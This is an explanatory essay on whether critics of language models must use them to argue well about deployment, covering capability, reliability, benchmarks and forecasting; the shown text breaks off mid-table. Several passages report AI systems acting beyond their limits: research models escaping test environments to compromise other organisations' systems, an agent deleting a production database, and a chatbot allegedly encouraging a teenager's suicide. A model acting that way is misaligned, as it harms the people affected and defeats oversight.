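# Must critics of language models know what the models can do? Capability knowledge and the refusal to use AI

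## The argument that critics need to know what the models can do

A language model, or LLM (for "large language model"), is a computer system that learns from text and produces text, program code or instructions for other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the model to predict text, using a huge body of web pages. They do this once, at great expense. The programmer who blogs as aphyr describes the result as a system that extends any string of words with a statistically likely continuation, much as a phone's autocomplete does.

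Developers then train most widely used models further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on feedback about which answers are better. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* illustrates the effect by having Claude, an Anthropic model, answer a history question in iambic pentameter. The training data probably contained few or no such exchanges, yet Claude produced recognisable, if clumsy, verse.

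An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, described the mechanism in November 2025 as a loop that prompts the model and runs any tool the model calls. An agent can run the code it writes, read the error message if the code fails, and try again, whereas a model in a chat window may leave the user to find the fault.

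Deployment means putting a model into use. A company may release it to the public or to a few customers, or an institution such as a hospital may adopt it for its own staff. A position on deployment can therefore concern a law, a purchase or one's own working habits.

As of December 2026, the strongest models, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Some of what they can do is alarming. Thorsten Holz (2026) noted in *Who checks what AI can do?* that research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems.

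Some people refuse to use language models. Others, mostly people who work with the models every day, reply that those who refuse lose their understanding of what they are arguing about. The argument has the following steps.

1. A position on deployment weighs costs against benefits.
2. The size of both depends on what the models can do.
3. Accurate beliefs about what the models can do require contact with current models.
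4. Blanket refusal, meaning declining every use whatever the task or model, removes that contact.
5. So people who refuse argue badly about the tradeoffs.

### Where the steps could fail

In some places, premise 1 is close to official policy. The first key principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is that interventions "should balance the technology's benefits and material risks". Critics, though, often do more than weigh benefits against risks. The open-source programmer Glyph (2026), in *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must*, separates his arguments about whether the tools work from his ethical, structural and aesthetic ones. Other critics mix them. Lyman (2026), in *The case against generative AI*, lists more than fifty reasons to reject the technology. Two of the headings concern exaggerated claims about its abilities and losses of productivity, objections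 that a better model would weaken. A better model would not affect the objection, under another heading, that companies built the technology on stolen labour. *Which objections depend on what the models can do* sorts objections in this way and tests premises 1 and 2 together.

Premise 2 looks obvious for benefits, and it holds for many harms too. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon makes this point against *The AI Con* (2025), in which the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that what companies sell as AI mostly does not work, but also document translators, illustrators and editors losing work to it. The essayist finds the two claims incompatible, since nobody would want output that was garbage. But both can be true, because an employer can dismiss an illustrator on the strength of a sales pitch, and the essayist concedes that some employers blame AI for layoffs that have other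 causes. Still, how far such harm spreads, and whether the employer later rehires the illustrator, depends a good deal on whether the tool does the job.

The main problem with the argument is the word "contact", which has to mean the same thing in premises 3 and 4. If it covers reading test results, watching a colleague work and following people who report carefully, premise 3 is very plausible but premise 4 is false, because a person can refuse every use and still do all of that. If contact means using the models oneself, premise 4 is true by definition, but premise 3 becomes the strong claim that reading and watching cannot do what personal use does, and that claim needs evidence. *What it means to know what a model can do* settles what an accurate belief would be, and *Whether accurate beliefs require using the models* tests premise 3. *The forms of refusal and the reasons for them* tests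 premise 4, since a person who declines some uses and accepts others keeps some contact even if contact means personal use.

Critics can also avoid relying on premise 3. In *LLMs / 2026-05-25*, Done (2026) suggests that they stop disputing whether models are good at particular tasks, assume that the technology will reach its full potential, and ask how that would affect life and business. This approach requires no up-to-date knowledge of any particular model. However, its conclusions apply to a future system, so they may give poor guidance on whether a hospital should buy the one on sale now.

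The step to 5 is weaker than it looks, because people who lack information on a point can stop arguing about it. Glyph did roughly this in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, an essay from June 2025. He admitted to "woefully little experience" with the tools and explained that his objections to cloud services and to how companies had gathered training data kept him from trying the versions that enthusiasts recommend. That fits premise 4 exactly. But he also conceded that the enthusiasts might be right about the tools' usefulness, and he stopped trying to prove otherwise. He still maintained that he would not want to work this way even if the tools were free, effective and ethically made, and more practice with them would not obviously have made that argument better or worse.

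When refusers argue badly, the cause may not be that they haven't used the models. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, May argues that academics and artists drop their usual standards for arguments against the technology because it threatens their livelihoods. If that is right, using an agent for a month would not improve their arguments much. *The case against blanket refusal, and the replies* returns to this point.

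### Ptacek's essay and its relatives

The best-known version of the argument is *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, which Thomas Ptacek published in early June 2025 on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io. Ptacek, who had shipped software since the mid-1990s, was addressing fellow programmers, friends he called smarter than himself who thought AI was a fad. He argued that they were judging the wrong thing. In his account, serious users ran agents, which read through a codebase, compiled it, ran its tests and corrected their own errors. Anyone who had tried and failed to code with a language model six months earlier, or who pasted broken code out of a ChatGPT window, was not using the models this way.

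Much of the essay shows how this changes particular objections. Programmers complained that models invent functions. Ptacek answered that when an agent's code calls an invented function, it fails to compile, the error goes back to the model and the model tries again, which more or less solves the problem for programmers. To the complaint that the code is mediocre, he replied that much code should be mediocre, and that the programmer is still responsible for reading it. He edited nearly everything he accepted from Gemini 2.5, then his preferred model. He also said that when he gave GPT-4o server logs during an incident, it found disk corruption within seconds on a machine his team had been complaining about for months.

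This is decent but narrow evidence for premise 3. It is one expert's testimony, from a field in which compilers and tests catch many mistakes automatically. Lawyers and nurses have no compiler to catch theirs. Ptacek himself limited his argument to software and said he was inclined to believe the sceptics in art, music and writing.

The essay is of little help with premises 1 and 2, because it leaves out most of the costs. Ptacek did not discuss energy use, disinformation, safety or public policy. On jobs, he conceded that things could get a lot worse for programmers. On the copying of code, he told programmers that they had no business complaining, given their own contempt for intellectual property. Ludicity, a software consultant and blogger, replied within days in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* that developers' fondness for piracy does not make it acceptable for very large companies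 to take wealth from working people. Ludicity is right about this, because showing that someone is a hypocrite does not answer their complaint. Ptacek therefore defends only the usefulness of coding agents, which is one benefit to be weighed against the costs.

Ludicity's other main objection is to the six-month rule. Enthusiasts had sounded just as sure six months earlier, when, by Ptacek's own account, the common ways of using the tools were not worth defending. If users praised worse tools just as warmly, their praise is a poor gauge of what the tools can do, and that counts against personal use as a route to accurate beliefs. This does not show that Ptacek was wrong about the agents of June 2025. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates what he calls an inflection point, especially for coding, to November 2025. By the six-month rule, both Ptacek's evidence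 and Ludicity's are therefore now out of date.

Willison (2025) endorsed Ptacek's essay on 2 June 2025, writing that its frustrated tone captured how it can feel to be an experienced programmer arguing that language models are useful. He noted that it had drawn 695 comments on the forum Hacker News in two hours. He later added a comment in which Ptacek explained that he had wanted less to persuade the sceptics than to break up an "unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments" about how the technology works. There he was complaining about ignorance, but the essay's call to be "done making space for bad arguments" is harsher. That call fits awkwardly with his closing prediction that the sceptics, once they came round, would make coding agents far better.

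Later writers stated the steps about refusal that Ptacek had mostly left implicit. In January 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, urged programmers to test AI tools over weeks of work, because a five-minute trial only confirms what the tester already believes. If the tools disappointed them, he said, they should try again every few months. He reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reproduced his recent changes to Redis from a design document in about twenty minutes. He also said that he did not want AI to succeed economically, so loyalty to the industry alone does not explain his argument.

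The engineer Charity Majors (2026) states premises 3 and 4 most plainly in *make ai boring again*: "You do not learn to govern a tool by refusing to touch it." Majors acknowledges many harms, including training on people's work without permission and using AI to help decide whom to jail, and she thinks they give technical people a duty to become experts. Andrej Karpathy has made a related argument about the gap between how users and non-users perceive AI, Dan Kagan-Kans about the political left, and Nicholas Carlini about whether language models are worth it.

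### Three conclusions that need different support

People who make this argument tend not to separate three conclusions: that debaters should know what the models can do, that debaters should use the models, and that the views of people who do not use them should count for less. Little does not separate them in *Effective AI Assessment Requires Real Experience*, which opens with the charge that the loudest critics do not use AI systems in any serious way. Little does not ask for critics who understand the technology until near the end, and says the most valuable views come from people who have spent significant time working with it. Little then warns that those who dismiss AI on outdated assumptions will be unable to contribute meaningfully to decisions about its deployment.

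The claim that debaters should know what the models can do needs the least support. It follows from premises 1 and 2 whenever the objection being debated depends on capability, and it leaves open how debaters get that knowledge. It applies to enthusiasts as well as critics. Reece (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Klabnik's complaint that both the pro-AI and anti-AI sides were making claims that anyone could easily check and find false. For people who will never run an agent, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* shows policymakers how to compare what a company says about its model with what the company tested, which may be only a set of multiple-choice science questions.

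An argument that debaters should use the models must also show that use teaches something reading cannot, and that the lesson is important enough to justify use by someone who thinks it is wrong. Ronacher (2025) offers some evidence for the first claim. Replying to Glyph in *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries*, he attributed his own much better results to skill he had built up over time. But a person can hold accurate beliefs about the models and still refuse to use them. A boycotter writing in Persuasion's *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks* accepts that recent models have improved vastly, yet is "more adamant" than before because the companies' conduct reminds the writer of social media. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, takes the models' abilities very seriously and tells fellow critics that they must adapt "even if we do not need to *adopt*". Some of the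 most important facts are also unavailable to users and refusers alike. Holz points out that tests of unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that run them, so practice with the public product would not reveal them.

The conclusion that non-users should count for less is the hardest to establish, and its defenders have offered the least support for it. They would have to show that not using the models impairs a person's judgement on the question at issue, and that a claim to be heard depends on that kind of judgement. Neither is obvious. A translator who has lost commissions to a language model knows what happened to them even if she has never used a chatbot. She may be badly wrong about how good next year's models will be, so it is reasonable to discount her forecast. That is no reason to discount her report of the loss or her view of what the companies owe her.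 *Technical knowledge, the right to be heard and policy views* discusses how far this distinction holds.

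## What it means to know what a model can do

A model's capability at a task is what it can do when someone has set it up well. Its reliability is how often it succeeds over repeated attempts and ordinary variations of the task. Its usefulness is what a particular person gains from it after paying for it and checking its output. People often confuse the three. Someone who says GPT-6 can draft a contract may have seen it draft a good one once, while a listener takes this to mean that a law firm would save money by using it.

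A model's score can depend heavily on the software used to run the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's researchers found that the software connecting the model to the games discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. The researchers switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

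OpenAI stood to gain from the higher figure. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, replied that standard settings keep comparisons between suppliers fair. That is a good reason to use the lower figure when ranking models. But the higher figure is the better guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because the lower one partly measures the effect of wiping the model's memory.

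So a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because it may show only that one setup failed. A success shows that the model can do the task, unless it was lucky or had seen the answer in training. Some models do seem to have been trained on test material. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used an earlier ARC test's private code for colours, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the test's name.

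Reliability needs separate evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime sceptic, found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but called the robustness of its abilities "THE key question". Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and can't be undone. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do far better, which is why compilers and tests were so important to Ptacek's argument.

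Even a capable and reliable model may not be worth using. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) barely criticized GPT-6 Astra itself, but he compared AI engineering to *neijuan*, a Chinese term for a system that demands ever more effort without improving output. People can also misjudge how useful AI is in their own work, as programmers did in a trial by the evaluation group METR, described in *Whether accurate beliefs require using the models*.

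### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves open

This phrase describes a mechanism, the way a system produces its output, and the description is roughly right. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The Argument's columnist gave the words "who was the president in 1880" to the base version of GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict text, and it continued the sentence with invented political history. Current chatbots answer the question, and the columnist concludes that calling them next-word predictors misleads readers. A commenter objected that later training only changes the predictions, so every language model is still a next-token predictor.

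The commenter is right about the procedure, but later training changes what the probabilities represent. In GPT-2 they estimate how a web page would continue, whereas in current chatbots they favour whatever scored highly in later training.

Neither description settles what the system can do. If a model continues "347 × 28 =" with "9,716", and does equally well with numbers that were not in its training data, it can multiply as well as predict tokens. Likewise, a model that writes out a correct proof one token at a time has proved the theorem.

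Knowing how a model works does help people guess where it will be strong. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper argues that current models can automate work in a domain if the base model knows enough about it and answers in that domain can be checked exactly. This helps people decide what to test, but they still have to run the tests. The word "only" in "it only predicts the next word" suggests the stronger claim that a system built this way could never do certain things. That claim needs an argument, and the best-known one comes from Bender.

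### Bender's argument about form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

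A system trained only on form is given a vast number of expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller conclude that this is too little for it to learn which intents go with which expressions. They conclude that it is also too little for learning conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts.

Their illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies to A without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus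 cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

The conclusion about meaning does not by itself imply anything about test scores. A system might write code that runs without grasping anyone's intentions, since whether code runs does not depend on what its author grasped. Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This prediction is hard to refute, because whenever a model passes a test, a defender can say that the test was not sensitive enough. Their examples are more definite. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

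In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues built on this argument in a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". The phrase spread widely and attracted critics. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points to an early version of GPT-4 that had supposedly trained on text alone. When testers asked it to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. Gyges also cites a 2024 finding by Huh and colleagues that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow. Text apparently carries much more information about physical objects than the octopus story suggests. This is good evidence that catapults and bears are poor examples of what text-only training rules out.

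Gyges's other main point is that Bender and Koller's argument, as they stated it, does not cover the systems that people argue about today. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings, but developers now also train models on images, on whether code passes its tests and on people's ratings. Gyges quotes Bender and Koller's concession that tests included with a body of code would give a learner "partial grounding", from which it could conceivably learn the meaning of the programming language Java.

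Gyges goes further and concludes too quickly that such systems have meaning by Bender and Koller's own standard. A passing test connects a piece of code to what the code does, but it doesn't connect a condolence letter to what the writer wanted to convey. The concession covers such intents only as far as the training data represents them.

Gyges calls the argument circular, so that no observation could refute it, but also says that observation has refuted it. These objections are consistent only if they apply to different parts of the argument. The thesis about meaning is close to true by definition, and the evidence counts against the prediction about performance.

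Bender has not changed position. In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still manipulate only linguistic form. She warns that readers make sense of any fluent text by imagining a mind behind it, a habit that misled users of the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. This worry is relevant to premise 3, because it suggests that conversation with a model may inflate a person's opinion of it. (*The forms of refusal and the reasons for them* covers her views on refusal.)

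In a footnote she also disputes the word "capabilities". In her view, claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite sets of test questions and remain unsupported without a theory of why the system beats chance. Her point about extrapolation is correct and important, since a model that does well on a bar exam may not be able to handle a client. But she asks too much in requiring a theory. Doctors had good grounds for believing that aspirin relieves pain decades before anyone could explain how. Success on fresh cases supports claims about similar untested ones. Some achievements, such as a model's proof that solves an open problem in mathematics, involve no extrapolation at all.

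### Why people who have used the models disagree

Two people who have both used language models often have different views of what the models can do, partly because capability is uneven across tasks. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding team and later directed AI at Tesla, posted a two-part explanation of this difference on X.

What people know about what models can do depends partly on the age and price of the model they have used. Many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year, saw it make silly mistakes and based their opinion on those. They had not used the agents that programmers were paying for, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

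The other is uneven progress. Karpathy argued that even a person who pays $200 a month may notice little change if they use the model for search, writing or advice, because recent gains had been concentrated in technical fields. He gave two reasons, which Willison (2026) quotes. First, a computer can check whether a programming answer is right, for example by running tests, and developers can use the result to train the model. Essays are much harder to judge that way. Second, companies earn more from programming tools, so they assign more of their staff to them.

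Willison added the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which as of April 2026 ran on a much older and weaker model. This misleads people because talking aloud to ChatGPT feels like using the most advanced version. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A sceptic who tested "ChatGPT" by talking to it that spring could have described its blunders accurately and still learned almost nothing about Codex.

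Karpathy was describing what he saw in his own feed, without measurements, and some of the details are now out of date. By November 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown was advertising access to GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month, in a post that *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Price therefore explains less of the gap than it did in April. Uneven progress probably explains more of it, and it means that enthusiasts who program all day, like the critics, see an unrepresentative sample.

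People call this unevenness jagged capabilities, meaning that a model is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look equally hard to people. GPT-5.6 Sol's record in mathematics and puzzle games looked like an extreme case, though part of the contrast came from the test's settings. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. It argues that models' strengths follow a pattern, because models are strong where they have had task-specific training and a way to check answers. If so, a person who had never used a model but knew how developers trained it could predict a good deal about what it can do. Models now do very well on the puzzle games, which is some evidence against that account because the designers made the games unlike existing ones.

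Jaggedness makes it risky to generalise from a single feat. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accepts that the model is amazing but accuses prominent enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Critics make the same mistake when they judge language models in general by a clip of a chatbot failing a simple question.

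### How quickly a true belief can expire

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how quickly an accurate belief about models' abilities can become outdated. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who completed the same level.

| When | Best result on the standard setup | Best result on an adapted setup |
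|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | under 1% | no figure |
| September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure comes from the Foundation's paper, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize on the November results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that the model reached 100% only on the adapted setup. The standard setup gives every model the same plain interface, and the model must select which notes to carry forward. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July.

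The contrast in March was a little less stark than it sounded. The Foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games. Still, the claim that the best models could barely play was right in March and badly wrong by September.

The test's designers also made a wrong forecast, even though they had spent months designing and testing the games. They had expected that even when models solved a game, they might need many more moves than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

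ARC Prize does not regard these scores as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A perfect score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could run an office. But it is a strong reason to date any claim about what models cannot do, since the claim may stop being true.

Beliefs about what models *can* do usually stay true longer than beliefs about what they cannot do, because new models tend to keep the abilities of old ones, though not always. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet often fails to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past.

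### Scoring beliefs about models

A good way to test someone's knowledge of a model is to have them estimate the probability that it will succeed at each task, because confidence matters as well as correctness. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If a person gives a model a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and it solves about 70, the person is well calibrated on those tasks.

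A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For each task, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the model succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The score is the average over all the tasks:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the forecast for task i, and oᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

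Suppose a model solves 8 of 10 programming tasks, and a sceptic had given it a 20% chance on each. The sceptic's squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each success and 0.04 for each failure, an average of 0.52. An enthusiast who said 90% each time averages 0.17. Now suppose the same model solves only 3 of 10 tasks of another kind, such as planning an event around several people's unstated wishes. With the same forecasts, the sceptic averages 0.22 and the enthusiast 0.57.

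| Forecast | Model solves 8 of 10 | Model solves 3 of 10 | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Always 90% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% on the first set, 30% on the second | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.185 |

The sceptic and the enthusiast are right about different tasks. They get the same score over all twenty, and both do worse than someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. The best forecaster in the table knows which kind of task the model is good at, but cannot tell which individual tasks it will solve.

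An accurate picture of a jagged model requires telling its strong areas from its weak ones, as well as calibration. Someone who gave every task a 55% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated, because the model solves 11 of the 20, but would still score about 0.25.

Few people have had their beliefs about language models scored like this. One early attempt was *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a web game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. He suspected that most people who spoke confidently about the models' limits did not know what current models could do. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of France is, and entered the probability that GPT-4 would answer it correctly. Other questions involved Wordle, the populations of US states, and making words from a set of letters.

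The game appears to have used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A results page lists 6.908 for the question on state populations, the penalty for giving a probability of 0.1% to what happened.

The game was better for humbling players than for measuring how well the public can predict what GPT-4 can do, because Carlini invited readers to send in questions that revealed surprising strengths or weaknesses. Almost anyone will look badly calibrated on questions chosen for surprise. The game also tested GPT-4 as it was at launch, which Carlini warned was "AGES ago in LLM time". In a later essay, *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he turned to predictions and remarked that people with very confident opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident five years earlier.

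Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how such beliefs form. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated the chance again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did generalise, they followed consistent patterns, and a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their minds.

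These patterns fit people better than they fit language models. Participants who saw a correct answer to a question about players swapping positions in a football team became more confident of a correct answer to a nearly identical question. Meta's Llama-2 got the first question right but the second wrong.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in practice if users misjudge what it can do. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users of the simpler model may soon learn to give it only arithmetic, but users of the stronger one may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it problems it will get wrong.

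The researchers then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the beliefs people would be likely to form matched the actual answers of eight models. When mistakes mattered little, so that a person would use a model if it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best match, at 0.569. When a person would demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379. The scores in that setting were close, though, and the best model, a much smaller one called Alpaca, reached only 0.392.

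The study has other limits as a guide to people's beliefs in 2026. All eight models are now obsolete. The beliefs in that last test came from a statistical model of the survey answers, because nobody asked the participants about GPT-4 directly. Participants also saw only one answer before revising their estimates, while a programmer who has worked with a model for months has seen thousands and may or may not generalise from them any better.

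## Which objections depend on what the models can do

We can test premises 1 and 2 by asking whether an objection to language models would gain or lose force if the models got much better and everything else stayed the same. If it would, the objection is capability-dependent, and anyone who raises it needs to know roughly what the models can do. If it wouldn't, the person raising it doesn't need to follow the benchmarks.

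The most common objections divide as follows.

| When models improve, the objection gets | Objections |
|---|---|
| Weaker | factual errors, false citations, poor code |
| Stronger | job loss, surveillance, cyberattacks, loss of human control |
| Neither, or barely | training on people's work without consent, the conduct of the companies |

Energy use does not clearly belong in any row, and several of the others behave less neatly than the table suggests.

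### Errors

In 2025 the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide full of books that a chatbot had invented. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital rights activist, uses the episode as an example of what goes wrong when employers automate. His complaint would not apply to a model that never invented books. Complaints about poor code also depend on what the models can do, and Ptacek spends much of his essay reporting that these complaints had already become weaker.

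Total harm from errors, though, depends on how often people use a model as well as on its error rate. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per use and people use it twenty times as often, the number of errors doubles. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Cory Doctorow argues in a Red Pepper interview (McGuirk, 2026) that people who merely oversee a machine gradually lose the ability to spot its mistakes, and that these mistakes tend to look very much like correct answers. So this objection probably weakens more slowly than the error rate falls.

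### Harms from models that work

*Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) deals mostly with objections that get stronger as models become more capable. The essay is a written version of a keynote Carlini gave to language model researchers in October 2025. Near the start, he discloses that he works at Anthropic and would gain financially if language models succeed, but says he would not work there if he thought the models were definitely bad for society on balance.

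He borrows a grid from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The grid sorts applications by whether they work and whether they do harm.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Works | autocomplete | the subject of Carlini's essay |
| Does not work | asking a model for a joke | predicting from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal |

Software sold as a way to recognise criminals by their faces harms people because it cannot do this. Carlini sets such products aside and devotes the essay to harms that arise because language models do work.

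Carlini's evidence on cyberattacks shows how fast such a harm can grow. CyberGym, which a Berkeley group released in 2025, tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities in about a thousand programs. The best model in the group's paper scored about 13%. By November, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 reached 66% when given thirty attempts. Some of that rise may come from the extra attempts, but he argues that counting them is fair because an attacker can tell at once whether an attack has worked and, if not, try again.

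Some of the harms he describes require only that models be moderately skilled and cheap. Malware can now read every file on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter about whatever it finds, such as an affair or a lie on a CV. A human criminal could do this too, but not to thousands of people at once. Likewise, following someone around a city used to take several people, which limited how many residents a government could watch.

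Premise 2 therefore holds for these harms. Carlini says much the same when he writes that the risks a person considers important depend largely on how good they expect the models to become. If he knew that models were about to stop improving, he would advise researchers against working on the more speculative risks. If he knew that models would soon do anything a person can do, he would turn to the long-term risks, which include losing control of them. In November 2025 he found both futures plausible. (He recommends writing if-then statements in advance to keep oneself honest, an idea that *Basing safety and deployment decisions on measured capabilities* takes up.)

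Two of his own examples do not fit the grid well. In one, a programmer connects a model to a company's production database without checking its work, and the model deletes the database. In the other, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. In both cases the model failed badly, but it could do harm only because people relied on it. Such harms occur only when people trust a model that still fails, so they may get worse for a while as models improve and then ease.

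Carlini's job is a reason for some caution, since a company that sells models benefits when people think they are powerful, even alarmingly so. But the essay doesn't read like an advertisement, because he declines to say whether language models are worth it and complains that about 80% of the conference's papers were about making models better, while at most 20% had anything to do with safety.

### Energy

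Carlini's discussion of energy is mainly about electricity prices. One gigawatt supplies about a million American homes, and New York City uses about ten gigawatts. By most reports, power makes up less than 10% of a data centre's costs, so its owner can outbid households without adding much to the total. Some people living near data centres had already seen their bills more than double. He argues that better models would make this worse because companies would pay even more to run them.

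The programmer ntietz was less worried in *Can I ethically use LLMs?* (2025). By ntietz's figures, training Meta's Llama 3 took about 500 megawatt-hours, roughly what a large jet uses in seven hours, and that energy is spread over all later uses of the model. A small model on a home computer draws about as much power as an old light bulb. ntietz concluded that even the large models probably do not affect the climate much. These figures describe models that are now old. They do not contradict Carlini's, because a data centre can push up local electricity prices while adding little to global emissions.

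What better models do to total energy use depends on two quantities:

Total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

Total energy use can rise even as models become more efficient, because people give more tasks to more useful models. If a new model needs half as much energy per task and people give it three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by half. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, first observed when demand for coal grew even as steam engines became more efficient. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports that the economist Torsten Slok has applied the idea to jobs, but it applies to energy at least as well.

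Companies also build data centres to meet the demand they expect, so part of their energy use depends on what investors believe about future models. The energy objection probably gets stronger as models improve, unless efficiency improves faster than use grows or the new electricity comes from clean sources.

### Consent and the companies' conduct

If a company was wrong to copy people's writing, music and pictures without asking, making a better model does not change that. But people who complain about training data often have several objections. ntietz thinks it is probably fine to train on public material if people have a reliable way to opt out, and is more troubled when the resulting model replaces the people who made the material. The complaint about consent depends very little on capability, while the complaint about replacement gets stronger as models improve, since a model that writes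 bad songs would threaten few songwriters. A third complaint, that models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word, may get weaker, because developers can treat it as a fault and fix it.

Model capability also affects objections to the companies' conduct only indirectly. A higher benchmark score does not excuse a company that misleads the public or takes scarce water from people near its data centre. But it may bring the company more customers and influence, which would make the same conduct do more damage.

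ntietz is an example of someone whose position did not follow the benchmarks. After using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, regularly and training colleagues to use language models well, ntietz stopped, although the models were "more capable than ever", because the ethical questions were still open.

### A worked example

Since some objections weaken as others get stronger, a better model can make deployment either better or worse overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a tool 1,000 times. Each use is worth 5, each error costs 60, and fixed costs are 1,000. If p is the error rate and M is the cost of any misuse that the model makes possible, then:

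Net value = 1,000 × (5 − 60p) − 1,000 − M

| Case | Value of uses | Cost of errors | Fixed costs | Cost of misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| 1% error rate | 5,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 | +3,400 |
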